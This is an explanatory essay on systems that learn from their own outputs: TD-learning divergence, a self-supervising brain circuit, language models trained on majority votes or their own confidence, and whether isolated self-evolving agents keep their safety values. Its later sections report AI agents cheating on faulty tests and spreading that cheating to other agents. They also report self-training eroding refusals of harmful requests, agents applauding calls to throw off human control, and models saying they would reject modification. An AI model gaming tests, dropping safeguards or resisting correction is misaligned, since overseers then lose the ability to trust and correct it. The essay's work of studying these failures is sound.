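Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has the same fault on a larger scale. In a common textbook version, six states all lead to a seventh, which leads to itself, and every reward is zero. One parameter is added once to each of the six values and twice to the seventh. When updates to the six states raise that parameter, the seventh value rises by more, which raises the target for all six. Updates to the seventh state push the parameter back down, but they are too few and too weak to offset the increases if the learner updates all seven states equally often. The estimates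 grow without limit, although the parameters could represent the correct values exactly.

#### Why this is not a rational bubble

This differs from a rational bubble, where the price of an asset that pays nothing rises forever. In the bubble, each price is exactly right given the next one, so the pricing error is always zero.

In the two-state example, the first state's value is w and the discounted value of its successor is 1.9w. The error is the difference, 0.9w, so the values are consistent only when w is zero, and the inconsistency grows with w. If traders could buy an asset for 1 and its discounted resale value were 1.9, they would bid up the price until the gap closed. The learner also raises the lower value, but both values depend on w, so the higher one rises by more and the gap widens.

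A bubble also differs from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example because its growth occurs within a single valuation, in which later dates have higher prices. In their example, the values of the same two states keep rising as each update replaces one inconsistent valuation with another. Engineers can detect this failure because the temporal-difference error rises along with the estimates, but that check would not reveal a bubble, because a bubble is self-consistent.

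### A brain circuit that supervises itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of the brain in which some circuits spend much of their time learning from their own output. The basic part is a short-term predictor. It receives information about the situation, which Byrnes calls the context, and learns to output what a supervising signal will be, say, 0.3 seconds later.

A switch selects the predictor's supervising signal. Usually it feeds the predictor's own output back as the correct answer, but occasionally innate circuitry overrides that output with its own signal. For example, a predictor might control the release of digestive enzymes. If the animal is already eating and has too few enzymes, the innate circuitry triggers the release of more, whatever the predictor's output. If enzymes have been flowing for a long time without food arriving, it stops the release.

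Suppose the context is constant and there is no override. The predictor gives the same output from moment to moment, and that output is also its target. The error is zero and the connections between neurons don't change, whether the output is high or low. This is the same equation as for a single reward-free state that leads back to itself with γ = 1, where any number is a solution. (Byrnes leaves discounting out for simplicity.)

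Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt calm, and he enjoyed climbing ladders afterwards. On Byrnes's account, the fear predictor kept confirming itself because nothing around the boy changed. Eventually an innate circuit overrode it and calmed the body, which created an error that the predictor learned from. Byrnes acknowledges that this explanation is speculative.

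When the context changes, the circuit can learn without any override. The new situation produces a new output, which becomes the target for the output just before it. If someone feeling cold thinks of a warm sweater upstairs, the thought of fetching it can gain value from the expected comfort. This is bootstrapping, as in temporal-difference learning, except that an override replaces the prediction, while temporal-difference learning adds the reward to it.

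A commenter objected that outputs other than a constant can also have zero error. If the predictor is trained to predict 0.3 seconds ahead, any output that repeats every 0.3 seconds will match its target perfectly, including a rapid oscillation between high and low. The commenter added that overly strong feedback could start such oscillations, and wondered whether this might explain epileptic seizures.

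Byrnes replied that the predictor computes its output from the context and the strengths of its connections, so the output cannot change unless one of them does. The connections could change over many seconds, but that is too slow to produce an oscillation several times a second. The commenter answered that a real neuron can fire rhythmically on a steady input, and that a predictor with some way to track time could produce a repeating signal. Byrnes still did not see how it would learn a rhythm that was not in the outside data. Seizures have many causes, and some begin in brain areas that probably do not make this kind of prediction.

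The commenter is right about the equation, which allows infinitely many repeating outputs as well as every constant one. Byrnes's reply relies on assumptions outside the equation about what this kind of predictor can compute and how fast it learns. If those assumptions hold, they rule out the repeating outputs but still allow every constant one. Neither side tested this with a simulation, and Byrnes says he had only worked through the circuit in his head.

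## What happens when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The brain circuit in Byrnes's model learns from its own output whenever nothing overrides it. Developers train language models in a similar way when they have questions but no correct answers to score against. The training program scores the model's responses by how well they agree with one another, or by how confident the model was when it wrote them.

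### Scores without an answer key

The most common method is majority voting, the 1-or-0 reward that Zuo and colleagues used. The training program usually subtracts the average reward from each response's reward. If six of ten attempts at an arithmetic question give the answer 12, the average is 0.6, so those six score +0.4 and the other four −0.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make whole responses, including their reasoning, more likely if they have positive scores and less likely otherwise.

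Confidence rewards need no vote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. He and colleagues compare majority voting with four rewards based on these probabilities:

- self-certainty, which is higher the further the model is from treating all next tokens as equally likely;
- token-level entropy, which penalizes the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens;
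- trajectory-level entropy, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote;
- probability, which multiplies the probabilities of those tokens together.

### How agreement reinforces itself

He and colleagues argue that all five rewards sharpen the model, meaning that they concentrate its probability on responses it already favours. They show this most fully for majority voting, using a standard training objective. The objective is the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. If q(y) is the current probability of response y and π(y) is the new one, training maximizes:

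Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/q(y)]

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help. This means that r(y) − β·ln[π(y)/q(y)] must be the same for every response, so π(y) is proportional to q(y)·e^(r(y)/β). The reward is 1 for responses that match the majority and 0 for the others. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is therefore:

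p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.6, this is 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or 0.80. Applying the formula again gives 0.92. The table is for a question with only two possible answers.

| Updates | Majority answer's probability | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 97% | 3% |

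The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the model becomes equally certain in both cases.

He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, so the model ends up giving only responses that lead to this answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.7. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to p′. If every update reaches p′, the odds against the majority answer are multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, which is about 0.37 when β = 1.

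To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per update. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start remained so, and its share of the attempts rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. Ordinary training uses far fewer attempts, so chance matters more. With three attempts at a two-answer question and p = 0.6, the less likely answer wins the majority vote 35% of the time. Most of their other experiments leave out the penalty, so β has no direct counterpart there. These differences make the theorem a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

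### Early gains, then collapse

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward for agreeing with the majority vote kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

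The five rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. The probability reward produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a twenty-token response 0.12. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, since a model can easily predict text it has just written.

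He and colleagues varied four training settings, then combined the most stable choices. This delayed the collapse, but the model still failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Adding votes by sampling more attempts per question did not help either. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass with 8 or fewer.

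He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but self-certainty is a partial exception in their results. It stayed stable regardless of the number of attempts, though it improved the model very little. But in longer training runs of ten passes, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that self-certainty led to overconfident repetition. In their majority-vote runs, the model eventually gave the same final answer to every question.

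He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the two cases that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct while the preferred answer was still wrong.

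### How wrong votes can still help

Voting can make a model more accurate than its own initial majority answers, which could not happen if every problem settled on its initial majority answer. He et al. trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. Its majority answers were right 51% of the time before training, and its individual attempts were right 68% of the time afterward.

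Training on one problem must therefore change the answers to others. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems, but it improved on two sets of competition problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains the early gains by looking at a whole batch of problems. All the problems in a batch update the same parameters, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely for 82% of those problems.

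The paper tests this by corrupting correct labels. It compares the resulting updates with those from the true labels on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When a random 20% of the labels were wrong, the score stayed at about 1. When a rule based on response length determined which 20% were wrong, the score fell to 0.29. In all five models studied, the errors of majority voting behaved like random errors.

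This evidence covers only the early phase of training, because the main runs lasted about 20 steps. Even in that time, correct labels did better than voting. On a standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. The remaining question is how initially unrelated errors come to point in the same direction.

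### Why more problems can make training fail

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition can't explain the collapse, because the runs that collapsed repeated each problem less often. A run on 32 problems visits each one 600 times, and a run on 16,384 visits each about once.

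*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Its model starts with a problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus, and a vote among three attempts. Training changes the log-odds z = ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of plus. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and positive when plus is more likely.

An attempt that gives plus wins the vote unless both of the others give minus, so it wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)². An attempt that gives minus wins with probability 1 − p². A winning plus raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and a winning minus lowers it in proportion to p. Weighting each effect by how often it occurs gives the average change, which Ding calls the drift:

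F = p(1 − p)·[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p·[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise pushes z further away from zero. It is strongest when z is about ±1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 79%. Beyond that point it weakens because the model is already nearly certain.

This peak matters when problems share parameters. Suppose half the problems have z = 0.5 and half have z = −0.5, so their drifts cancel. If chance moves every problem 0.1 towards plus, to 0.6 and −0.4, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.047, and on average the problems push the shared parameters further towards plus. If the problems had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would give drifts of +0.076 and −0.084, which on average push the parameters back towards minus. A common shift therefore grows while the problems' log-odds are within 1.32 of zero and shrinks outside that range.

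Each problem in Ding's model has one parameter of its own and one that it shares with all the others. The coupling λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared one receives a contribution from every problem. If a is the size of each problem's log-odds, w a small common shift and η the step size, then:

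a grows at the rate (η/N)·F(a)

w grows at the rate η·λ²·F′(a)·w

Here F′ is the slope of the drift. Adding problems slows the growth of a but not of w, so the problems spend longer in the unstable range. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation. By the time the problems leave the range, the common shift has multiplied by:

e^(λ²·N·G), where G = ln[F(1.32)/F(a)] and a is the starting value

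For example, suppose the starting log-odds are 0.5, so the model gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, and λ is 0.1. Then F(0.5) is 0.0576 and F(1.32) is 0.0962, so G is ln(1.67) = 0.514. The shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 problems, 13 with 500, and 171 with 1,000.

In Ding's simulations, about half the runs collapse when the exponent λ²·N·G is around 2.6. In this example, that corresponds to about 500 problems (2.6/(0.01 × 0.514)), and the simulated threshold was 536. Above that threshold, the vote reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

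The figure of 2.6 comes from fitting the simulations, so a single match proves little. Stronger evidence is that nearly the same figure worked when Ding varied the coupling and the starting confidence, which moved the threshold from 60 problems to 8,740. Problems that started outside the unstable range never changed their answers, even in much longer runs. But Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations rather than measuring it in a language model, so the similarity to He and colleagues' range of 128 to 512 could be a coincidence.

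In the model, larger voting groups raise the number of problems needed for collapse, but they also strengthen the drift, so collapse can happen in fewer steps once there are enough problems. This is consistent with the finding that more attempts bring collapse sooner.

### Tests on a small network

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The networks learned briefly from correct labels, then from votes alone.

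One version of the network ran on both the original digits and a copy with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second result from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that pushes all answers the same way. None of this network's 168 runs collapsed, even with up to 2,048 problems. Ding then added a parameter that pushed all the answers together, and when the coupling was strong enough, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the collapse in these networks. Ordinary networks collapsed more often when they were given more problems or started out less certain.

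Predicting which networks would fail was harder. Ding measured each network before vote training and used the results to simulate the training. In 71% of cases, the simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. They were better at ranking networks by risk, though they underestimated the average chance of collapse, at 46% compared with a true rate of 71%. One confident network had a G of 0.000, which implies almost no growth of a shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

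Part of the problem is that the couplings change as a network learns. But they changed little in the ordinary networks, so Ding leaves those errors unexplained. He did not test a pretrained language model.

### Many equilibria, but no Bellman equation

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, every attempt matches the majority and earns the same reward. Subtracting the average reward then leaves every score at zero, so training on that question changes nothing, whichever answer the model gives. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 self-consistent sets of answers, and only one is entirely correct.

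These sets of answers resemble the many equilibria of an economy with money, and the selection among them is self-fulfilling. The answer the model gives most often tends to win the vote, and the reward for winning makes the model give it more often. The closest parallel is QuantEcon's economy in which people forecast inflation from the past, where forecasts just below and just above 3 led to different outcomes. For a single problem with two answers, the dividing line is p = 0.5, where the model is equally likely to give either one. The starting model is the main anchor, but chance in the early votes and the effects of shared parameters also influence which answers are selected. Because the starting model learned from human writing, the selected answers still reflect external information from before the model began training on its own votes.

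The resemblance is only an analogy, because majority voting involves no Bellman equation. It compares attempts at the same question, so there is no next state whose value could support the current state's value. The outcome can also be wrong in a way that a pure bubble cannot, because every attempt at a sum can give 12 when the correct answer is another number.

Ruling out one bad equilibrium doesn't ensure that training reaches the right one either. Ding added a bonus for keeping plus and minus equally common across the batch. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed to a single answer. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to about chance because the network became confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to give balanced answers.

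### Remedies inside the loop

One remedy is to add an external checker. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a vote to propose an answer and a proof checker to decide whether it is right. Other remedies still rely only on the model to judge its own answers.

Ye and colleagues still use votes to score a response, but they update only the reasoning, not the final answer's tokens, so the model can't raise its reward by directly making a popular answer more likely whatever the question. Their full method also gives partial credit to less common answers and has the model compare pairs of its own attempts. Training with this method stayed stable for ten passes, and on three models the average score was within 0.7 percentage points of the score from training on correct answers. When they removed the restriction on answer tokens, the collapse returned. This fits Ding's account, since he lists a bias towards particular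 answer tokens as one possible shared parameter, but neither paper tests the connection.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes three other changes. It treats every answer the model produces as possibly correct, with more weight on common ones. If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, it penalizes all 16 attempts. It also gives less weight to problems on which the original model was unsure. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics and science questions.

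| | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Majority voting | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Training on correct answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

RESTRAIN achieved almost all the benefit of having correct answers on the first model and about four-fifths of it on the second. The first model's accuracy fell to 37.5% without answer weighting, 42.1% without the penalty, and 47.7% without problem weighting.

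The problem weights come from a frozen copy of the original model. When Yu and colleagues recalculated the weights during training instead, the model collapsed after about 100 steps. The frozen copy therefore works as an internal anchor. It supplies no new information about which answers are right, but later training can't change it.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold from 3 votes to 5 reduced the first model's accuracy from 51.0% to 43.0%, and lowering the threshold to 2 reduced accuracy to 42.5%. Doubling the setting that controls how evenly the weight spreads across answers left the model at 37.0%, worse than before training. Yu and colleagues compare these settings by the model's scores on questions with known answers. A developer who chooses settings this way is using external feedback, even if the training uses none.

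## Do AI agents keep their values when they learn only from one another?

Language models can learn from one another as well as from their own answers. For example, one model can write questions and another answer them, with both learning from the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no such group can combine continuous self-evolution (the agents keep improving themselves), complete isolation (nobody outside corrects them) and safety invariance (they stay as safe as they were at the start).

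### The information argument

Wang and colleagues define safety by a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have under human safety standards. Nobody can write π* down, but they assume that almost all of its probability lies on a set of safe texts. If P(z) is the probability that the agents produce text z, their distance from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match:

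D(π*‖P) = Σ π*(z)·ln[π*(z)/P(z)]

Let Θ(t) stand for the parameters of all the agents after round t. The isolation condition is that, for anyone who already knows Θ(t), knowing π* would not help to predict Θ(t+1). Whatever the agents' parameters reflect about π* must therefore have been there at the start and passed through every later state. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives:

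I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

Here I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. In a hypothetical variation on the gardening example, the owner is equally likely to want the garden tidy or wild. One agent has a note about the owner's wish that is right 90% of the time, so it carries 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. A second agent copies the note but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The copy is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and carries only 0.32 bits. Further copying cannot restore the lost information.

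The example works because the owner's wish is uncertain. Mutual information with a fixed quantity is always zero, so the inequality is informative about π* only if π* is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues, however, define π* as one fixed distribution.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality means that information can't increase, but it can stay the same. If the second agent copies the note perfectly, the copy still carries 0.53 bits. A system that stops changing also loses nothing. One that keeps changing can avoid a loss by storing its original parameters, because its state then always contains all the information it started with.

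An agent can also be unsafe without losing any information about the owner's wish, for example if it reads the note and always does the opposite. Agents can become safer without learning anything new about π*. A model that recognises harmful requests but often complies could learn to refuse them more consistently.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the same inequality to capabilities and concludes that a closed loop creates no new information about a skill. Yet majority voting raised models' accuracy before the later collapse, even though nobody supplied correct answers. Since the inequality is compatible with a model getting better at mathematics, it doesn't by itself imply that a model must become less safe.

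### The assumptions behind the decline

The claim of decline depends on two further assumptions. One is finite sampling: in each round, the agents produce N texts and learn only from those. A type of text with total probability p is then missing from a round with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If N is 1,000, a type with probability 1% will almost certainly appear, but one with probability 0.1% will be missing 37% of the time.

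The other assumption, which Wang and colleagues call locality of maintenance, is that if neither a type of text nor anything similar appears in a round, that type's expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. This is plausible, but they do not prove it for language models, where training on one problem can strongly affect answers to others.

The theorem also starts from a late stage, when some important type of safe text, along with everything similar, has already become so rare that a round contains only a few examples or none. It doesn't show that a group of safe agents would ever reach that stage. The paper's abstract calls the erosion of safety inevitable, but the corollary is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

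A type can be lost in some rounds without declining on average. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that if agents exactly reproduce the frequencies in their latest sample, they follow the Wright–Fisher process, biology's standard model of how gene frequencies change by chance. A type with a probability of 0.1% falls to zero in 37% of cases, but its average in the other cases is 0.158%, so the overall average stays at 0.1%. But a type that reaches zero can't come back without outside help.

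Unsafe texts can disappear in the same way. If 99% of the texts are safe at the start, this process ends with only safe texts in 99% of runs and only unsafe ones in 1%. Sampling therefore reduces variety without favouring unsafe texts. For safety to decline on average, something else must favour them, such as a reward for completing tasks even when doing so is unsafe.

The divergence measure obscures this difference. A group that answers every request with the same polite refusal has an infinite divergence from π*, because it gives zero probability to many texts that π* allows. Wang and colleagues count this as a loss of safety, but it is a very different problem from helping people do harm.

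### The two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems built on the language model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner wrote questions, a solver learned from them by reinforcement learning, and the solver's results helped train the questioner. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory for later rounds.

After each round, the researchers used an automated attack to try to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests. They also asked the agents 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the reinforcement-learning system, the attacks succeeded more often over time, and the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Truthfulness also fell. In the memory system, resistance to the attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

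These results show a decline, but they are weak evidence that isolation caused it. The agents already gave harmful answers under attack at the start, when they scored 3.6, and no comparison group received outside correction. The isolation may also have been incomplete, because the reinforcement-learning system follows *Dr. Zero* (2026), a framework in which agents use an external search engine. *Dr. Zero* stopped training after three iterations because performance had usually peaked by then, so some of the decline over 20 rounds could come from training for too long.

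### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wang and colleagues cite selected conversations from it as further support for their theory. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined and began writing its doctrine. In another, agents applauded a post that urged machines to throw off human control. Wang and colleagues do not report how often agents objected to such posts.

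They treat Moltbook as a closed system, but people could post there through their agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how often this happened. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

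Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent might post irregularly for other reasons. But Li also traced six phenomena that drew wide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about isolated agents. Conversation on a forum also differs from the repeated retraining that the theorem describes.

### Other tests of drift under self-training

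Studies of individual models provide better evidence that safety can decline. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained by writing coding tasks for themselves and solving them. Running the code shows whether a solution works, so these models received external feedback about coding but none about safety. All of them became less safe. Another agent's parameters stayed fixed, but it stored strategies from three rounds of coding work. With those strategies available, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

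In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran two self-training methods on three small models for 500 steps. The models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. The refusal rate fell quickly during the first 200 steps and eventually levelled off at about 70–75%. This is a serious loss, but it doesn't suggest that safety was heading for zero. Longer training might still have reduced it further. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a decline in safety over up to 800 steps, even when the agents learned only from harmless experience.

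Liu and colleagues then added an internal anchor. They identified a set of features in each model, less than 2% of the total, that cause it to refuse harmful requests. During self-training, they penalised changes in those features from their original values. They prove that if this penalty stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C·√ε, where C is a constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the penalty will stay small, but in their experiments the method preserved safety much better than rewarding safe answers did.

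This counts against the three-way impossibility claim. The model keeps learning, and the anchor comes from its own starting state, so no new information about human standards enters during training. However, people supplied the harmful requests used to locate the features before training, and a stable refusal rate is only one part of safety.

#### When a harmless cue makes a model unsafe

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much larger decline. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learns to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model then becomes the next teacher.

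Researchers trained models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially answered safely, then tested them on 440 other unsafe requests. Qwen3 14B complied with 31% of these before training and 97% afterwards, and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B went from 26% to 94%. The higher figures come from the point in training when the models scored worst on safety. The cue "I like Owls" also had a strong effect, but "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lower.

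In a variation closer to agents teaching one another, a smaller model played a user who praised the refusals, but compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but training on specially selected ones did.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. If so, a small change in one direction is enough to cause the decline, even without the loss of rare safe answers that the theorem of Wang and colleagues relies on. A different cue can prevent the decline.

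A model can also pick up another model's preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a model only on its own outputs and a judge model's scores, and the model acquired a hidden preference of the judge. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. Such traits need not last, however. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies successive generations of models, describes earlier work in which seven traits usually faded or held steady.

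### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can change one another's behaviour even without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

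When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted program that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

Labeling a cheat as accepted affected how often agents copied it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But the label can't explain all of the cheating, because an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test.

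Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

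This resembles a convention, like accepting money because others do, although no agent holds an asset for resale. In the teams, the "accepted" label also came from an automated check, which is external feedback even though it was faulty. Once the check had approved a cheat, honest agents had trouble stopping it. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labelled accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

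The convention did not always persist without the examples that supported it. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

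Nobody retrained these agents, so the study doesn't show a lasting change in learned values. The spread also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Would agents protect their own values?

One argument that values should last is that an agent considering a change to itself has to judge the change by its present values. If it cares about honesty, it will expect a dishonest version of itself to deceive people, and will count that against the change. Agents that can foresee drift and control their own training therefore have a reason to prevent it, even when no human is watching.

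By this argument, an agent would protect whatever it values now, including its mistakes. It would also need more control over its updates than the models in these experiments had. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models initially refused the harmful requests used in training, but refusing gave them no control over the next update. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports formal work showing that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions. Whether language-model systems do so over long sequences of updates is an open question.

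In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Over 54 runs, every model usually included honesty, clarity and curiosity among its values. These values persisted even in a run with more than 100 revisions. The two Claude models stopped revising in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its own.

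The wording was less stable than this suggests. In 22 runs, a model at some point dropped all the terms for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. The study also measured the wording of the prompts more than the models' behavior. In a blind test of 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, the judge could not reliably tell which version gave better answers. The models' parameters never changed, and that alone could have kept the values stable, even if the models did nothing to protect them.

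*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested attitudes to modification more directly and found that training models on descriptions of themselves changed how often they said they would reject being modified. But the models only answered questions about imagined situations and had no access to their own parameters, so it is unclear whether they would act on those answers.

### Do nearly aligned agents correct themselves?

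A more hopeful claim is that agents with roughly the right values will improve them. An AI that wants to do what people want, and knows that it does not fully understand what that is, has a reason to keep learning, like the AI with the sealed envelope. If it learns in a Bayesian way and its starting beliefs are not too far wrong, it should approach the right values. The set of starting points from which this works is called a basin of attraction. The forecasts below 3 in QuantEcon's inflation example form such a basin.

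Isolated agents don't get the evidence this process needs. They can still correct mistakes they have enough information to recognise, such as helping with a request they know is harmful. But they can't discover a human wish that nothing in their training reflects. The inequality limits them here, because discussion among themselves can't add information about what people want.

Existing experiments provide little support for a basin of attraction, in which nearly safe models automatically return to safety. Liu and colleagues' models started out refusing almost every harmful request, and self-training made them refuse less often, which counts against this idea. The result doesn't rule out self-correction by agents that try to become better aligned and control their own training, because the models in these experiments did neither.

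## Does coherence make a set of values good?

An agent that nobody corrects can still look for contradictions among its own values and remove them. If coherent values were usually good, this would solve much of the problem of missing feedback.

### What the coherence theorems require

Decision theory has exact standards for coherent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the best-known ones in 1944. Their agent chooses among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Its preferences must satisfy four axioms:

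- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds at any other odds.

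The theorem is that such an agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) groups this result with similar ones by Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the utilities are unique except that one can multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

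The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them is costly. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one they like better. Starting with tea, they pay for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up where they began but 30 cents poorer.

The axioms rule out this cycle, but they don't favour any particular drink. In an invented medical example, a system gives a cure a utility of 10, continued illness 4 and death 0. An operation that cures 70% of patients and kills the rest has an average utility of 7, so the system recommends it over continued illness. Negating every utility gives the operation −7 and continued illness −4, so the system now advises against operating and ranks certain death highest. Its preferences still satisfy all four axioms, because reversing every preference leaves each axiom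 true. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number would only redescribe the same preferences, but multiplying them by −1 produces different ones.

The axioms are even less restrictive if nobody fixes how to describe the options. The person's preferences among the three drinks don't form a cycle if "juice straight after tea" counts as a different outcome from "juice". Armstrong's reward for doing exactly what a person does uses the same freedom to make any behaviour coherent.

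### The coherent Caligula

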